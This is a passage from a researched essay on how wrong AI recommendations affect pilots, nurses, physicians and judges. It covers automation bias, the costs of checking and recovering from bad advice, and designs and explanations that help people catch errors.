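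Smith and McCoy had already criticised the advice to keep the person "in the loop", meaning actively involved in the task. They pointed out that designers and pilots are both fallible, so a designer has to work out which mistakes each is likely to make in each situation. In the final report, Smith and colleagues call a rule against excessive automation too simplistic. They would rather have the computer search for good routes while the design keeps the pilot involved and guards against the pilot's errors.

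On the last flight, to New Orleans, the northern route was slightly shorter, but the storm was moving in that direction. Ten of the thirty pilots chose the southern route because it was safer, though it took about three minutes longer and used 2% more fuel. There was no objective way to say which choice was right, which limits what the computer could have decided for the pilots. Those who were given the automatic proposal showed at most a slight tendency to follow it.

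### Showing the situation or saying what to do

*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) examined a more immediate problem, how to handle an aircraft when ice builds up on it. The experiment compared a status display, which showed pilots the icing condition and left the response to them, with a command display, which showed them what to do.

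Both displays helped pilots when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the harm was greater with commands. The Hanover scenario suggested this kind of difference but could not establish it. The results also support the warning drawn from the red runway markings that a display can mislead even if it only describes the situation.

### Where the three experiments agree and differ

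In all three experiments, pilots who received wrong or incomplete advice tended to make worse decisions than pilots who received none, although the difference for the thunderstorm route could well be due to chance. Good advice was useful in all three. The route planner saved fuel on the Oakland flight, the icing displays helped when they were accurate, and all three AI versions sped up the decision after the engine failure in the simulator.

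The three cases differ in where the pilot could have found the missing fact. On the way to San Antonio, the screen showed the storms, and a pilot who looked closely at the gap between them could see why to reject the route. In the Hamburg scenario, the tablet showed nothing about traffic, so pilots had to think of it themselves. In the icing case, the display could be wrong, so the pilot needed some other indication of what was happening to the aircraft. A clearer screen might therefore have helped with the thunderstorms, but rearranging the airport table would not have revealed the queue at Hanover.

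The experiments also do not show whether pilots would be better off overall with recommendations. The researchers decided in advance to make the advice poor in one of three emergencies in the simulator and on one of four flights in the route planner. A system good enough for an airline to install should fail far less often. Pilots would benefit from its good advice more often, but they would also have less practice noticing when it was wrong.

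## What a wrong recommendation costs when it is noticed

How much a crew loses by rejecting a bad recommendation depends on how long the error took to find and on how much of the work the crew can still use.

### From doubt to a new decision

Suppose a crew is flying to Hamburg when the airport closes, and a decision aid recommends diverting to Hanover. The first officer remembers that several aircraft ahead of them were also going to Hamburg, so Hanover may be too busy. The recommendation could still be right, since the aid may have allowed for the traffic or Hanover may have room for everyone. The crew has to find out, perhaps by looking for traffic figures on the display and then calling air traffic control.

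The controller confirms that Hanover is filling up, and the crew rejects it eight minutes after the aid proposed it. An airliner at 450 knots covers 60 nautical miles (about 110 kilometres) in eight minutes, so an airport that was convenient at the start may now be behind them, and they have less fuel to reach the others. They spent those minutes learning about Hanover, so they now have to review the weather, runways and fuel for the remaining airports. Afterwards, the airline may ask why they didn't follow the aid's advice.

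The recovery cost is the extra time and effort people need to return to their own decision process after rejecting a recommendation. It consists of the reorientation and any justification, but not the decision itself, which the crew would have had to make anyway.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that operators who take over from an automatic system need cognitive skills to diagnose the fault. A crew that rejects a recommended airport often doesn't need a full diagnosis, but it helps to know roughly what went wrong. If traffic was the problem, the crew should ask about traffic at the next airport too. If Hanover merely felt wrong, they can't tell whether the aid's second choice has the same flaw.

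Noticing a wrong recommendation and recovering from it can also take seconds. A crew that knows the proposed airport is closed will reject it immediately and can return to their earlier plan if they had one.

### What a rejected answer leaves behind

Once the crew has ruled out Hanover, the aid's recommendation is of no further use to them. The aid may have worked out the weather and the fuel on arrival correctly for twenty other airports, but the crew can't use those results if it displays only its conclusion. A pilot who finds one wrong warning in a table of airports and warnings can disregard it and keep using the rest. Zhang wants people to have this kind of control over an aid, so that an error doesn't make it useless.

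A list with a second and third choice is only a partial remedy, because if the aid did not account for traffic when it ranked Hanover first, it did not account for it when ranking the others either.

Unlike a recommendation of the wrong airport, a slightly wrong dose can still be a reasonable place to start, as the sepsis experiment suggested.

NASA slides on human factors describe a more general trade-off, in which a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. They add that transparency can reduce these problems if it helps people stay aware of the situation. An aid that shows the table behind its recommendation of Hanover would at least leave the crew with the table if they noticed that the recommendation was wrong.

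### A simple time model

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how these costs add up. Let S be the time a crew needs to decide alone, V the checking cost and R the recovery cost, all in minutes, and let p be the share of recommendations that are right. If the crew notices every error and accepts every right answer, the expected time per decision is

V + (1 − p)(S + R)

The crew always has to check the recommendation. When it is wrong, they also have to recover from it and make their own decision. The table uses S = 10 and R = 3.

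| Checking cost | Share of right recommendations | Average time | Time when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 90% | 5.3 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 90% | 9.3 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 70% | 11.9 minutes | 21 minutes |

With a four-minute check, the aid nearly halves the average time. With an eight-minute check, it saves only 42 seconds. If 30% of the recommendations are wrong, the crew would be faster without it. The eight-minute check saves time only if about 85% or more of the recommendations are right. If checking takes longer than deciding alone, even a perfect aid slows the crew down.

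In an emergency, the time a decision takes when the recommendation is wrong matters more than the average time. Suppose the last suitable airport will be out of reach in 15 minutes. A crew deciding alone would finish with five minutes to spare. A crew that first has to reject a wrong recommendation would need 21 minutes, or 17 with the quicker check, and would be too late in both cases. The crew could limit the delay by abandoning any check after two minutes, but would then also discard correct recommendations that take longer to confirm.

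The formula is too pessimistic because it counts checking and deciding as separate jobs, whereas a crew that compares Hanover with other airports is already making part of its own decision. If half of the eight minutes went toward that decision, the 21 minutes would fall to 17. The formula may also be too optimistic because it uses the same V for right and wrong recommendations. A crew may quickly confirm an answer it expected but take much longer to settle a serious doubt.

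### Four pilots on AI as a burden

For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021) interviewed four pilots who averaged 9,230 flying hours. Three were test pilots who had flown fighters, and the fourth had flown for an airline. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and covered cooperation within the crew, existing automation and AI.

All four pilots were open to AI in principle, for example to help diagnose faults or suggest options in complex situations. They mainly worried that it would fail when a flight no longer went to plan. Aviation has procedures for most events, but a captain may depart from them when the situation demands it, and the pilots doubted that software could do the same. One called automation "a dream" when everything goes as planned, but said it sometimes can't keep up when pilots have to deviate. He had tried a research prototype of an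 intelligent assistant that didn't think ahead, and said he would throw a co-pilot like that off the flight deck.

Another pilot expected that alerts prepared for one mission would no longer fit once the mission changed. The crew would then have to dismiss the alerts, or tell the system about the change, when they were busiest. He also recalled engineers who wanted to stop an aircraft from entering a forbidden area. He told them the system could warn him about the area but must never keep him out, because his mission might be inside it.

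The pilots mentioned trustworthiness less often, though they wanted an explanation when the system's advice differed from what they expected. The researchers concluded that imperfect AI must not increase a pilot's workload, and that pilots must be able to bypass it without effort.

The four test pilots are a small and unusual sample. The researchers were confident that more interviews would have produced similar results, since all four shared the main concern. Later interviews support this to some extent, as seven of eight pilots would only use a system they could rely on. But none of the original four had experienced a highly critical incident, so they were partly guessing how an aid would affect them in one. They also tended to picture AI as an artificial colleague, which sets a high standard. Pilots who pictured a table with coloured warnings might have worried less about whether the aid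 could think ahead.

### Clumsy automation

Earl Wiener, who studied automation in airliners, coined the term "clumsy automation" for what these pilots feared, a system that reduces workload when it is already low and increases it when it is high.

Some of the early evidence comes from heart surgery. In *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, Cook, Woods and colleagues (1991) observed a new computer system being introduced in a group of operating rooms. They found that it constrained the staff, who adapted both the system and their own tasks to get the work done. In *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, Cook and Woods (1996) followed physicians using a new patient-monitoring system through 22 anaesthesia procedures, most of which involved a heart-lung machine. The system created mental and physical burdens that tended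 to occur together at the busiest times.

This was a monitoring system that did not recommend treatments, so a system can be clumsy even without making recommendations. But recommendations may add another risk, because an AI is probably most accurate in routine cases, which people also find easiest.

We can extend the invented example to show this. Suppose 90 of 100 diversions are routine. Crews take five minutes to decide these without the aid and two minutes to check a recommendation, which is right 98% of the time. The other ten are unusual. Crews take 20 minutes to decide these without the aid and 12 minutes to check a recommendation, which is right only half the time. If recovering from a wrong recommendation still takes three minutes, the aid shortens a routine diversion from five minutes to about 2.2 but lengthens an unusual one from 20 minutes to 23.5. The average falls from 6.5 minutes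 to 4.3, so an airline that measured only the average would miss that the aid slowed crews on the hardest diversions.

### AI-resilience

Zhang wants imperfect output to harm users as little as possible. He calls this property "AI-resilient", a term from *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (Gu, Arawjo and colleagues, 2024). In *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) define an AI-resilient interface as one that lets users notice the choices an AI has made for them and gives them enough context to judge those choices. They observe that design guidelines often recommend easy ways to dismiss or correct an AI's output, which only help people who have already noticed a problem.

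Glassman gives an example from her own use of a search engine. She looked up the daily dose of folate in pregnancy and got two extracted answers that differed by a factor of ten, so she opened both sources. One quoted a recommendation from 1992, and the other applied only to pregnancies with a higher risk of neural tube defects, a group of birth defects. She had to read further to sort this out, but she also learned about a distinction she hadn't thought to ask about. If the search engine had shown only one answer, she would have had less reason to look.

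Glassman and colleagues argue that a second AI that points out the first one's errors isn't enough, because the user then has to check its output too. Their preferred example is a reading tool by Gu and colleagues. It keeps the whole document instead of summarizing it, and makes some words more prominent so that people can skim. If the AI plays down an important word, the word is still on the page. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) describes a study that took a similar approach with legal experts, using prototypes that retrieved and displayed existing text without generating any.

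The reading tool was the only one that Glassman and colleagues believed fully met this demanding standard. When a decision is urgent, noticing and judging an error is also not enough to make it harmless. Even if a crew could see instantly that a recommendation was wrong (V = 0 in the time model), they would still have to recover, so they would need 13 minutes instead of 10.

### Alerts that hospital staff override

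*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2019 study of an early-warning score for deteriorating patients at two hospitals. The score produced 175,357 alerts, sometimes more than 100 in a day for one patient, and nurses ignored 86% of them. The system had no detectable effect on how many patients died or went to intensive care. In other studies, staff overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

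These counts do not measure how much time the alerts took. If we guess that dismissing one takes ten seconds, the ignored alerts add up to about 420 hours, but the nurses may have barely looked at many of them. Some of the ignored alerts may also have been correct. Still, under the time model, working without the aid takes less time when few recommendations are right, so people might stop checking them. If they do, they will also miss some correct alerts.

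A system with far fewer alerts had better results. COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses promptly acknowledged nearly all of them and usually accepted them. In-hospital deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after COMPOSER was introduced, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

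There is little data on the full consequences of a noticed error, at least for AI agents in nursing. In *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 reports and found no proof that these systems reduced nurses' workload over a complete episode of care. They also found no study that evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error, and they want future studies to include the work of verifying and correcting. The simulator times for the Hamburg scenario don't provide this data, because most of the pilots who received only recommendations never noticed the error.

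### When the recommendation becomes the default

Overriding a recommendation can be risky for the decision maker even when it takes no time. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a recommendation as a default, so that a mistake hurts the decision maker more if it came from departing from the recommendation. For example, a judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice may face a backlash if the defendant then commits a crime. The mistake may also feel worse, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains relative to a reference point, and the recommendation may set that point.

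In the model, a person chooses between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as releasing them. Let a be the cost of playing safe when the outcome would have been good, and b the cost of taking the risk when the outcome is bad. To minimise the expected cost, the person should take the risk as long as the probability of a bad outcome is no higher than

a / (a + b)

Now add a penalty d for taking the risk against a safe recommendation and being wrong. When the recommendation is to play safe, the person's limit falls to

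a / (a + b + d)

Suppose a = 1, b = 4 and d = 5. Without the penalty, the judge releases defendants whose risk is at most 20%, but with it, that limit falls to 10% when the recommendation is to jail. Suppose the judge receives such a recommendation, weighs it along with what the defendant said in court, and puts the risk at 15%. Release is the better choice, because its expected loss is 0.6, compared with 0.85 for jail. But the penalty raises the judge's own expected loss from release to 1.35, so the judge jails the defendant.

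This judge recognises that the recommendation is probably wrong and follows it anyway. An experimenter might record this as overreliance, but helping the judge detect errors would not change the choice.

The penalty influences decisions most when the right choice is uncertain, because a judge who is sure of the outcome has no reason to fear being penalized. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty never improves the expected result, and that in some situations any recommendation is worse than none. Without the penalty, a correctly interpreted recommendation can't make the expected result worse. They suggest that the algorithm should less often give the recommendation people are afraid to override, or give none when it is unsure. This withholds some information, but it lets people act on their own knowledge without the penalty.

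These results are theoretical, though McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Albright, which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks in bail decisions. The results also assume that people would use recommendations optimally if there were no penalty for overriding them. If people reject correct recommendations too readily, some penalty could improve their decisions. A hospital that requires a written reason for every override may prevent some careless ones, but it also adds work to every justified one.

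## Wrong recommendations that go unnoticed

A crew that has overlooked an error in a recommendation doesn't suspect that anything is wrong, unlike a judge who follows a recommendation for fear of a backlash. The crew therefore makes no effort to recover, and it may not think about the other airports again until the one it chose turns out to be full.

One common reason people miss wrong recommendations is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, such as a proposal to divert to an unsuitable airport. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which people miss something because the system did not flag it. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods give an invented example of an omission in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*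 (AI Frontiers, 2025). A weather monitor fails to detect a microburst, a sudden strong downdraught, as an airliner approaches San Francisco, and the aircraft is losing height fast by the time the crew notices.

The boundary between errors of commission and omission is not always clear. In another of their examples, a dashboard labels a deteriorating patient "low risk" and the nurse moves on to other patients. Acting on the wrong label is an error of commission, but the harm comes from what the nurse then fails to do.

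Unnoticed errors are also hard to count. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) used three language models to label 1,339 reports from a public database of AI incidents, and found that incidents involving overreliance had increased as AI spread. But the reports cover only incidents that someone eventually noticed.

One way around this is to plant errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes how an organisation could do so with its own staff. An investigator instructs the AI to give a false answer with a very short explanation, and flags anyone who accepts it as potentially over-reliant. They may not be over-reliant, because accepting the AI's answers can still be a sound strategy if it is rarely wrong. Most of the experiments below also plant errors or select cases in which the AI was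 wrong.

### Laziness and deliberate deferral

Someone may accept a wrong recommendation without trying to judge it, or because they have decided, sensibly or not, that the AI would probably do better than they would. In automation bias, the person tries to judge the case and believes the judgement is their own, but the recommendation has changed what they look at or how much weight they give it. Ibrahim and colleagues write that overreliance typically arises without people intending to hand over responsibility.

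A rival account holds that people overrely on AI because they weigh effort against benefits. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, ran five studies in which a total of 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. Payment was one factor that affected how much they overrelied, which implies that some overreliance is a choice about effort.

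That choice is easier to make in a maze than in a cockpit. Most of the pilots who accepted a route between two thunderstorms had worked out alternatives first, so a lack of effort does not explain their mistake. Each explanation probably applies to some people, but we can't tell which applies by counting the wrong recommendations they accept. The remedies differ, because better pay or a reprimand may help only people who aren't already trying.

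### Nurses with a misleading prediction

Morey, Rayo and Woods ran a much larger experiment at Ohio State University, which they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each assessed ten historical intensive-care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), they always saw the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. The display then came in four versions:

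- no help from the AI
- a predicted percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations marking data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale of 0 to 10 according to the university, or 1 to 10 according to the researchers' article. Good ratings were high for the emergencies and low for everyone else.

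The researchers reported that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Adding them to the prediction changed little, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, had overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had.

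These percentages compare participants' ratings with how well the participants could tell emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. They do not count patients harmed or wrong decisions. To see how a result can be more than 100% worse, suppose a nurse sees two patients, the AI is badly wrong about both, and she rates each one halfway between her own judgment and the AI's recommendation.

| Patient | Her rating without AI | Rating the AI suggests | Halfway |
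|---|---|---|---|
| Needs emergency care | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Stable | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

Her ratings of the two patients are 6 points apart in the right direction without AI, but 1 point apart in the wrong direction with it. The gap has fallen by 7 points, from 6 to −1, so by this measure she does about 117% worse. If she did exactly 100% worse, she would rate the two patients the same.

The example also suggests how nurses can fail on cases they handle well alone. The nurse still uses her own judgment but combines it with the algorithm's, which is reasonable if she can't tell which is better. But the algorithm in the experiment performed poorly on some cases that unaided participants found easy, and in those cases any compromise made the answer worse. To combine their strengths with the algorithm's, participants had to recognise which cases it had misjudged. Follow-up analyses suggest that they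 could not do this reliably.

Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore conclude that neither a lack of effort nor conscious offloading explains the results, and that the AI changed how participants thought. Either explanation is hard to rule out from ratings, because a student who barely looked at the chart would also have failed to recognise a wrong prediction. Participants were recruited through a course activity, and no patient depended on their answers. The figures also describe the best and worst predictions, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how its nurses would do over an ordinary month.

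### Testing people and software together

The experiment used joint activity testing, a method the group has been developing since 2020. Testers give people a range of cases, including difficult ones, and measure how people perform when the AI does well, moderately or badly. They look at these results separately instead of averaging them.

The nursing results show why testing the nurses and the algorithm together might be worth the trouble. Separate tests would have shown that the algorithm struggled with certain cases and that the nurses managed those same cases easily. A hospital could reasonably have concluded that the nurses would catch the algorithm's errors. The researchers say that each technology they have tested looked impressive in isolation, and that every test revealed significant vulnerabilities.

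Studies that include only correct advice can't show whether wrong recommendations go unnoticed. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, tested only correct diagnostic advice, to keep the study to a reasonable length. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance.

Joint activity testing is slower and more expensive than an automated test of an algorithm, and it needs expertise in planning and statistics. It also can't cover every way a system might fail. Morey, Rayo and Woods warn against simply patching the failures it finds, since patches can introduce new ones. They would rather the tests focus on whether people recognise and recover from unexpected errors.

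### Physicians given deliberate errors

Jabbour and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2023 that clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model. More recent trials have used language models, which can present a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources.

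Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments then scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Outcome | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
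|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (95% CI 10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If that advice helped them equally, the entire difference came from the other three, where the reasoning score would have been about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the second group may never have seen an error.

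However, the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. If a physician would have misdiagnosed a case alone, correct advice would have prevented the error and wrong advice would not, so the group given wrong advice would score lower even if nobody in it had been misled. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias, but the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice.

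A third group without AI would have helped to separate the two. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had already compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. Since everyone in the Pakistani trial had taken the AI course, the trial also can't show whether the course helped, only that it did not make physicians immune to wrong recommendations.

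In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. This time both groups received the errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a coloured rating of each recommendation based on the judgements of three other language models. That group's reasoning scored 7.6 points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9), so at least some of the other group's mistakes were avoidable, but the average doesn't show how many came from accepting the planted errors.

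The newer model makes only a limited difference to these results because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Both trials measured how physicians respond to a plausible mistake, not how often ChatGPT makes one. A more accurate model would give physicians fewer wrong diagnoses to catch, but it would also give them more reason to stop checking.

### Does overreliance grow with use?

Many experiments on reliance ask people to make 20 to 50 decisions in a row. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), suspected that such a long series might cause overreliance, because people get tired and stop thinking. They asked 47 participants to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options. A prediction from a simple statistical model appeared above each biography.

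The researchers divided the tasks into ten blocks of five, each with exactly one wrong prediction. Some participants did all 50 tasks in one sitting. Others did one block at a time and waited at least an hour for the link to the next. In both groups, some participants also saw explanations, which were coloured highlights on the words that had influenced the prediction.

The table shows the share of participants who accepted the wrong prediction in the first and last blocks. The figures are approximate and come from the trend lines the researchers fitted to their data.

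| Arrangement | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| One sitting, no explanations | 47% | 60% |
| One sitting, with explanations | 47% | 60% |
| Ten sessions, no explanations | 56% | 51% |
| Ten sessions, with explanations | 58% | 71% |

Overreliance grew in three of the four groups and fell slightly in the fourth. Participants also got faster. In the group that worked in a single sitting without explanations, the fitted time per biography dropped from about 24 seconds to 10.

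These trends are less certain than they look because each group had only about 12 people, so one person's answer could change the overreliance rate in a block by 8 percentage points. The researchers advise caution about the group in which overreliance fell.

Participants also accepted more of the correct predictions over time. Their overall agreement with the model rose by roughly 7 to 11 percentage points, far more than greater acceptance of wrong predictions could explain, since only one in five predictions was wrong. So some of what looks like growing complacency was participants becoming less likely to reject correct predictions. Because the model was right 80% of the time, the increase in agreement could even have improved their overall accuracy.

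The researchers had expected shorter sessions to keep overreliance from growing, but participants with ten sessions were significantly more overreliant on average. Zhang later suggested that familiarity with a recommendation system may make people overrely on it, regardless of how the work is scheduled. That is possible, but participants with ten sessions complained that there were too many, so the breaks may not have made the work less tedious.

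*Who's Sense is This?* (2026) gives another possible reason for growing reliance, based on research on AI-assisted design. Good early results give people a good impression of the AI, and because it is fast, they are tempted to use its output directly more and more often. This can't easily explain the growing reliance in the biography tasks, because everyone saw a wrong prediction within the first five, unless they failed to notice it. It may be more relevant to a hospital system that is right for weeks before its first serious error.

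People can also learn with practice when to rely on an AI. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 lay people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. With an AI trained on balanced data, participants got better over time at telling when to rely on it. Having too many dengue cases in the training data disrupted this learning.

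Asking for an answer first may have helped, but the experiment at least shows that overreliance does not have to grow.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about professionals. Participants sorting biographies needed no special knowledge and could gain a voucher of at most €15. A nurse who works with the same aid for a year might learn which kinds of patient it misjudges, or she might get used to it and check its recommendations less. Which happens depends partly on how often she hears what became of her patients, because people can only learn from errors they find out about.

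### How a wrong answer gets through

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a given value and adjust too little. The nursing results fit this, since participants' ratings followed the red bar even though the vital signs were on the same screen. In the sepsis experiment, physicians likewise chose the exact treatment the AI named more often than they would have without the AI, even when it was a poor choice.

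But a prediction is evidence, and a nurse who gives it some weight isn't necessarily anchored by it. The nursing study did not vary when nurses saw the prediction. The clearest test would be to show it to some nurses before they look at the chart and to others afterwards. If they were only weighing evidence, the order should make little difference.

A recommendation can also narrow the search for other information. In the simulator, every pilot who was given only recommendations and considered the recommended airports chose Hanover. Clinicians using language models skimmed the output for a cue that confirmed what they were looking for. But we can't tell from the concern ratings whether the nurses searched less. They may have overlooked an abnormal vital sign, or seen it and assumed the algorithm had taken it into account.

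Sometimes the relevant fact is missing from the display altogether, like the traffic at Hanover, but a person can supply it. At a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, an AI system flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure for sepsis, and the hospital's protocol called for intravenous fluids. A nurse examining her noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant that the fluids could have flooded her lungs. The charge nurse insisted on following the alert, but the first nurse refused, and a physician gave the patient a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

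This nurse found the problem by looking at the patient. If he had checked the alert only against the measurements that triggered it, he might well have agreed with it. Adding dialysis to the display could prevent this error, but it would not have helped the participants in the nursing study, who already had the contrary evidence in front of them.

### Whether experience protects people

The nurse in Nevada had 14 years of experience, but that may not explain what he noticed. Morey, Rayo and Woods write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Their experiment is a weak test of whether experience matters, because only 12 of its 462 participants were licensed nurses, though the students varied in clinical training and the analysis accounted for this.

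Other professionals have also missed errors. The physicians in Pakistan had medical degrees and recent training in AI, and the pilots who chose Hanover flew for airlines. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six cases that a language model had made up. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that skilled people may accept plausible errors, especially when they lack the time to evaluate them.

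We would need a different kind of experiment to find out how much experience helps. Researchers could give the same wrong advice to large groups of novices and experts, and compare each group with similar people who had no AI. Experts would probably make fewer mistakes in total because they know more, so it would be more interesting to see whether the wrong advice added fewer mistakes among experts than among novices.

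Professionals' accounts of their own checking are not good evidence that they would catch a wrong recommendation. In *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*, an interview study, most nurses were cautious about AI and said they would check its results by hand. They may well do so, particularly in emergency departments, where they know how quickly a patient can change. But a misleading prediction influenced participants in the nursing experiment even though they had the data they needed to check it, so a person can check conscientiously and still agree with a wrong answer.

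### Experiments that found less overreliance

Zhang cites studies in which people rejected good recommendations, though he more often finds that they accept too much advice. Ibrahim and colleagues describe research on "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations or stop using a system. One possible reason is that they have seen it make errors.

The sepsis experiment found no clear overall harm from imperfect advice. Physicians who received a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it, so they must have rejected or adjusted many of the poor ones. They all specialised in critical care, and they could adjust a dose without rejecting the whole recommendation. The nursing students could also adjust their answers on a scale, so the form of the answer can't be the only reason the results differed.

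By contrast, nurses at the two hospitals had seen a great many alerts from an early-warning score and had learned to ignore most of them. Participants in the nursing experiment saw only ten cases, each with a prediction built into the chart, and had little opportunity to learn when the prediction was wrong. So a nurse who ignores an alert at work could still be misled by a percentage on a chart.

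## What helps a person detect a wrong recommendation

To detect a wrong recommendation, a person needs evidence from outside the recommendation, such as the catheter that the nurse in Nevada saw when he examined his patient. Checking that evidence also has to take less effort than making the decision alone, or the person might as well ignore the recommendation.

Many checks are either too slow or not independent of the recommendation. Comparing the route between two thunderstorms with the computer's forecast was quick, but the same computer had recommended the route. Comparing a recommended airport with every other one in range is independent, but it saves little or no time.

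### Explanations that make an answer checkable

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation of an AI's answer helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets them check whether the answer is correct. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that the maze has a solution, a person has to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are quick to check but probably take exponential time to find. The check is limited, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.

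A good check can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly alone and gets help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell from the AI's explanations whether it is right, they can accept its correct answers and classify the rest themselves. Their expected accuracy is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. The gain is small for so much checking, but the AI's errors don't lower accuracy.

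Most explanations in experiments don't let a person check whether the AI's recommendation is right. Feature-based explanations, one of the most common kinds, show how much each part of the input influenced the AI. If an AI calls a film review positive, it might highlight a phrase praising the special effects, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source that gives Einstein's birthplace looks similar on the screen, but it settles where he was born.

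A feature-based explanation can expose a blatant error, for example if an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because an AI can also be wrong for a plausible reason. It can also be right for a bad reason, and then the person may reject a correct answer or have to solve the problem from scratch to check it.

Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of study and task. In the five where the explanation let people verify the recommendation, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, recommendations with a confidence score and no explanation achieved the same result. The results were already public when Fok and Weld sorted the explanations, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

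Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They expect that drawing the path to the recommended exit would not help much, but drawing the shortest path to each exit would. An explanation of why Hanover is suitable has the same weakness as drawing only one path, because it doesn't show the crew whether Berlin is better.

### Mazes and biographies

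Two experiments on when explanations reduce overreliance seem to contradict each other.

Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI chose correctly 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone did in pilot tests. In the first study, 340 participants saw either the AI's suggestion alone or the suggestion with its path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall. Highlighting reduced overreliance in 50 × 50 mazes but made no clear difference in 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 mazes.

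Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explanations helped in easy cases but not in hard ones. They used the biography task from the study of growing overreliance. Their 200 participants chose among teacher, professor, physician, surgeon and psychologist. Everyone saw the AI's suggestions, and 97 also saw the highlights.

The researchers selected 14 biographies that the AI got wrong and that most volunteers in a small pilot study had classified differently from the AI. This made it more likely that anyone who agreed with the AI on these had been swayed by it. Each participant saw five of them with the AI's suggestion, mixed among 14 biographies that the AI got right.

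| | Mazes | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
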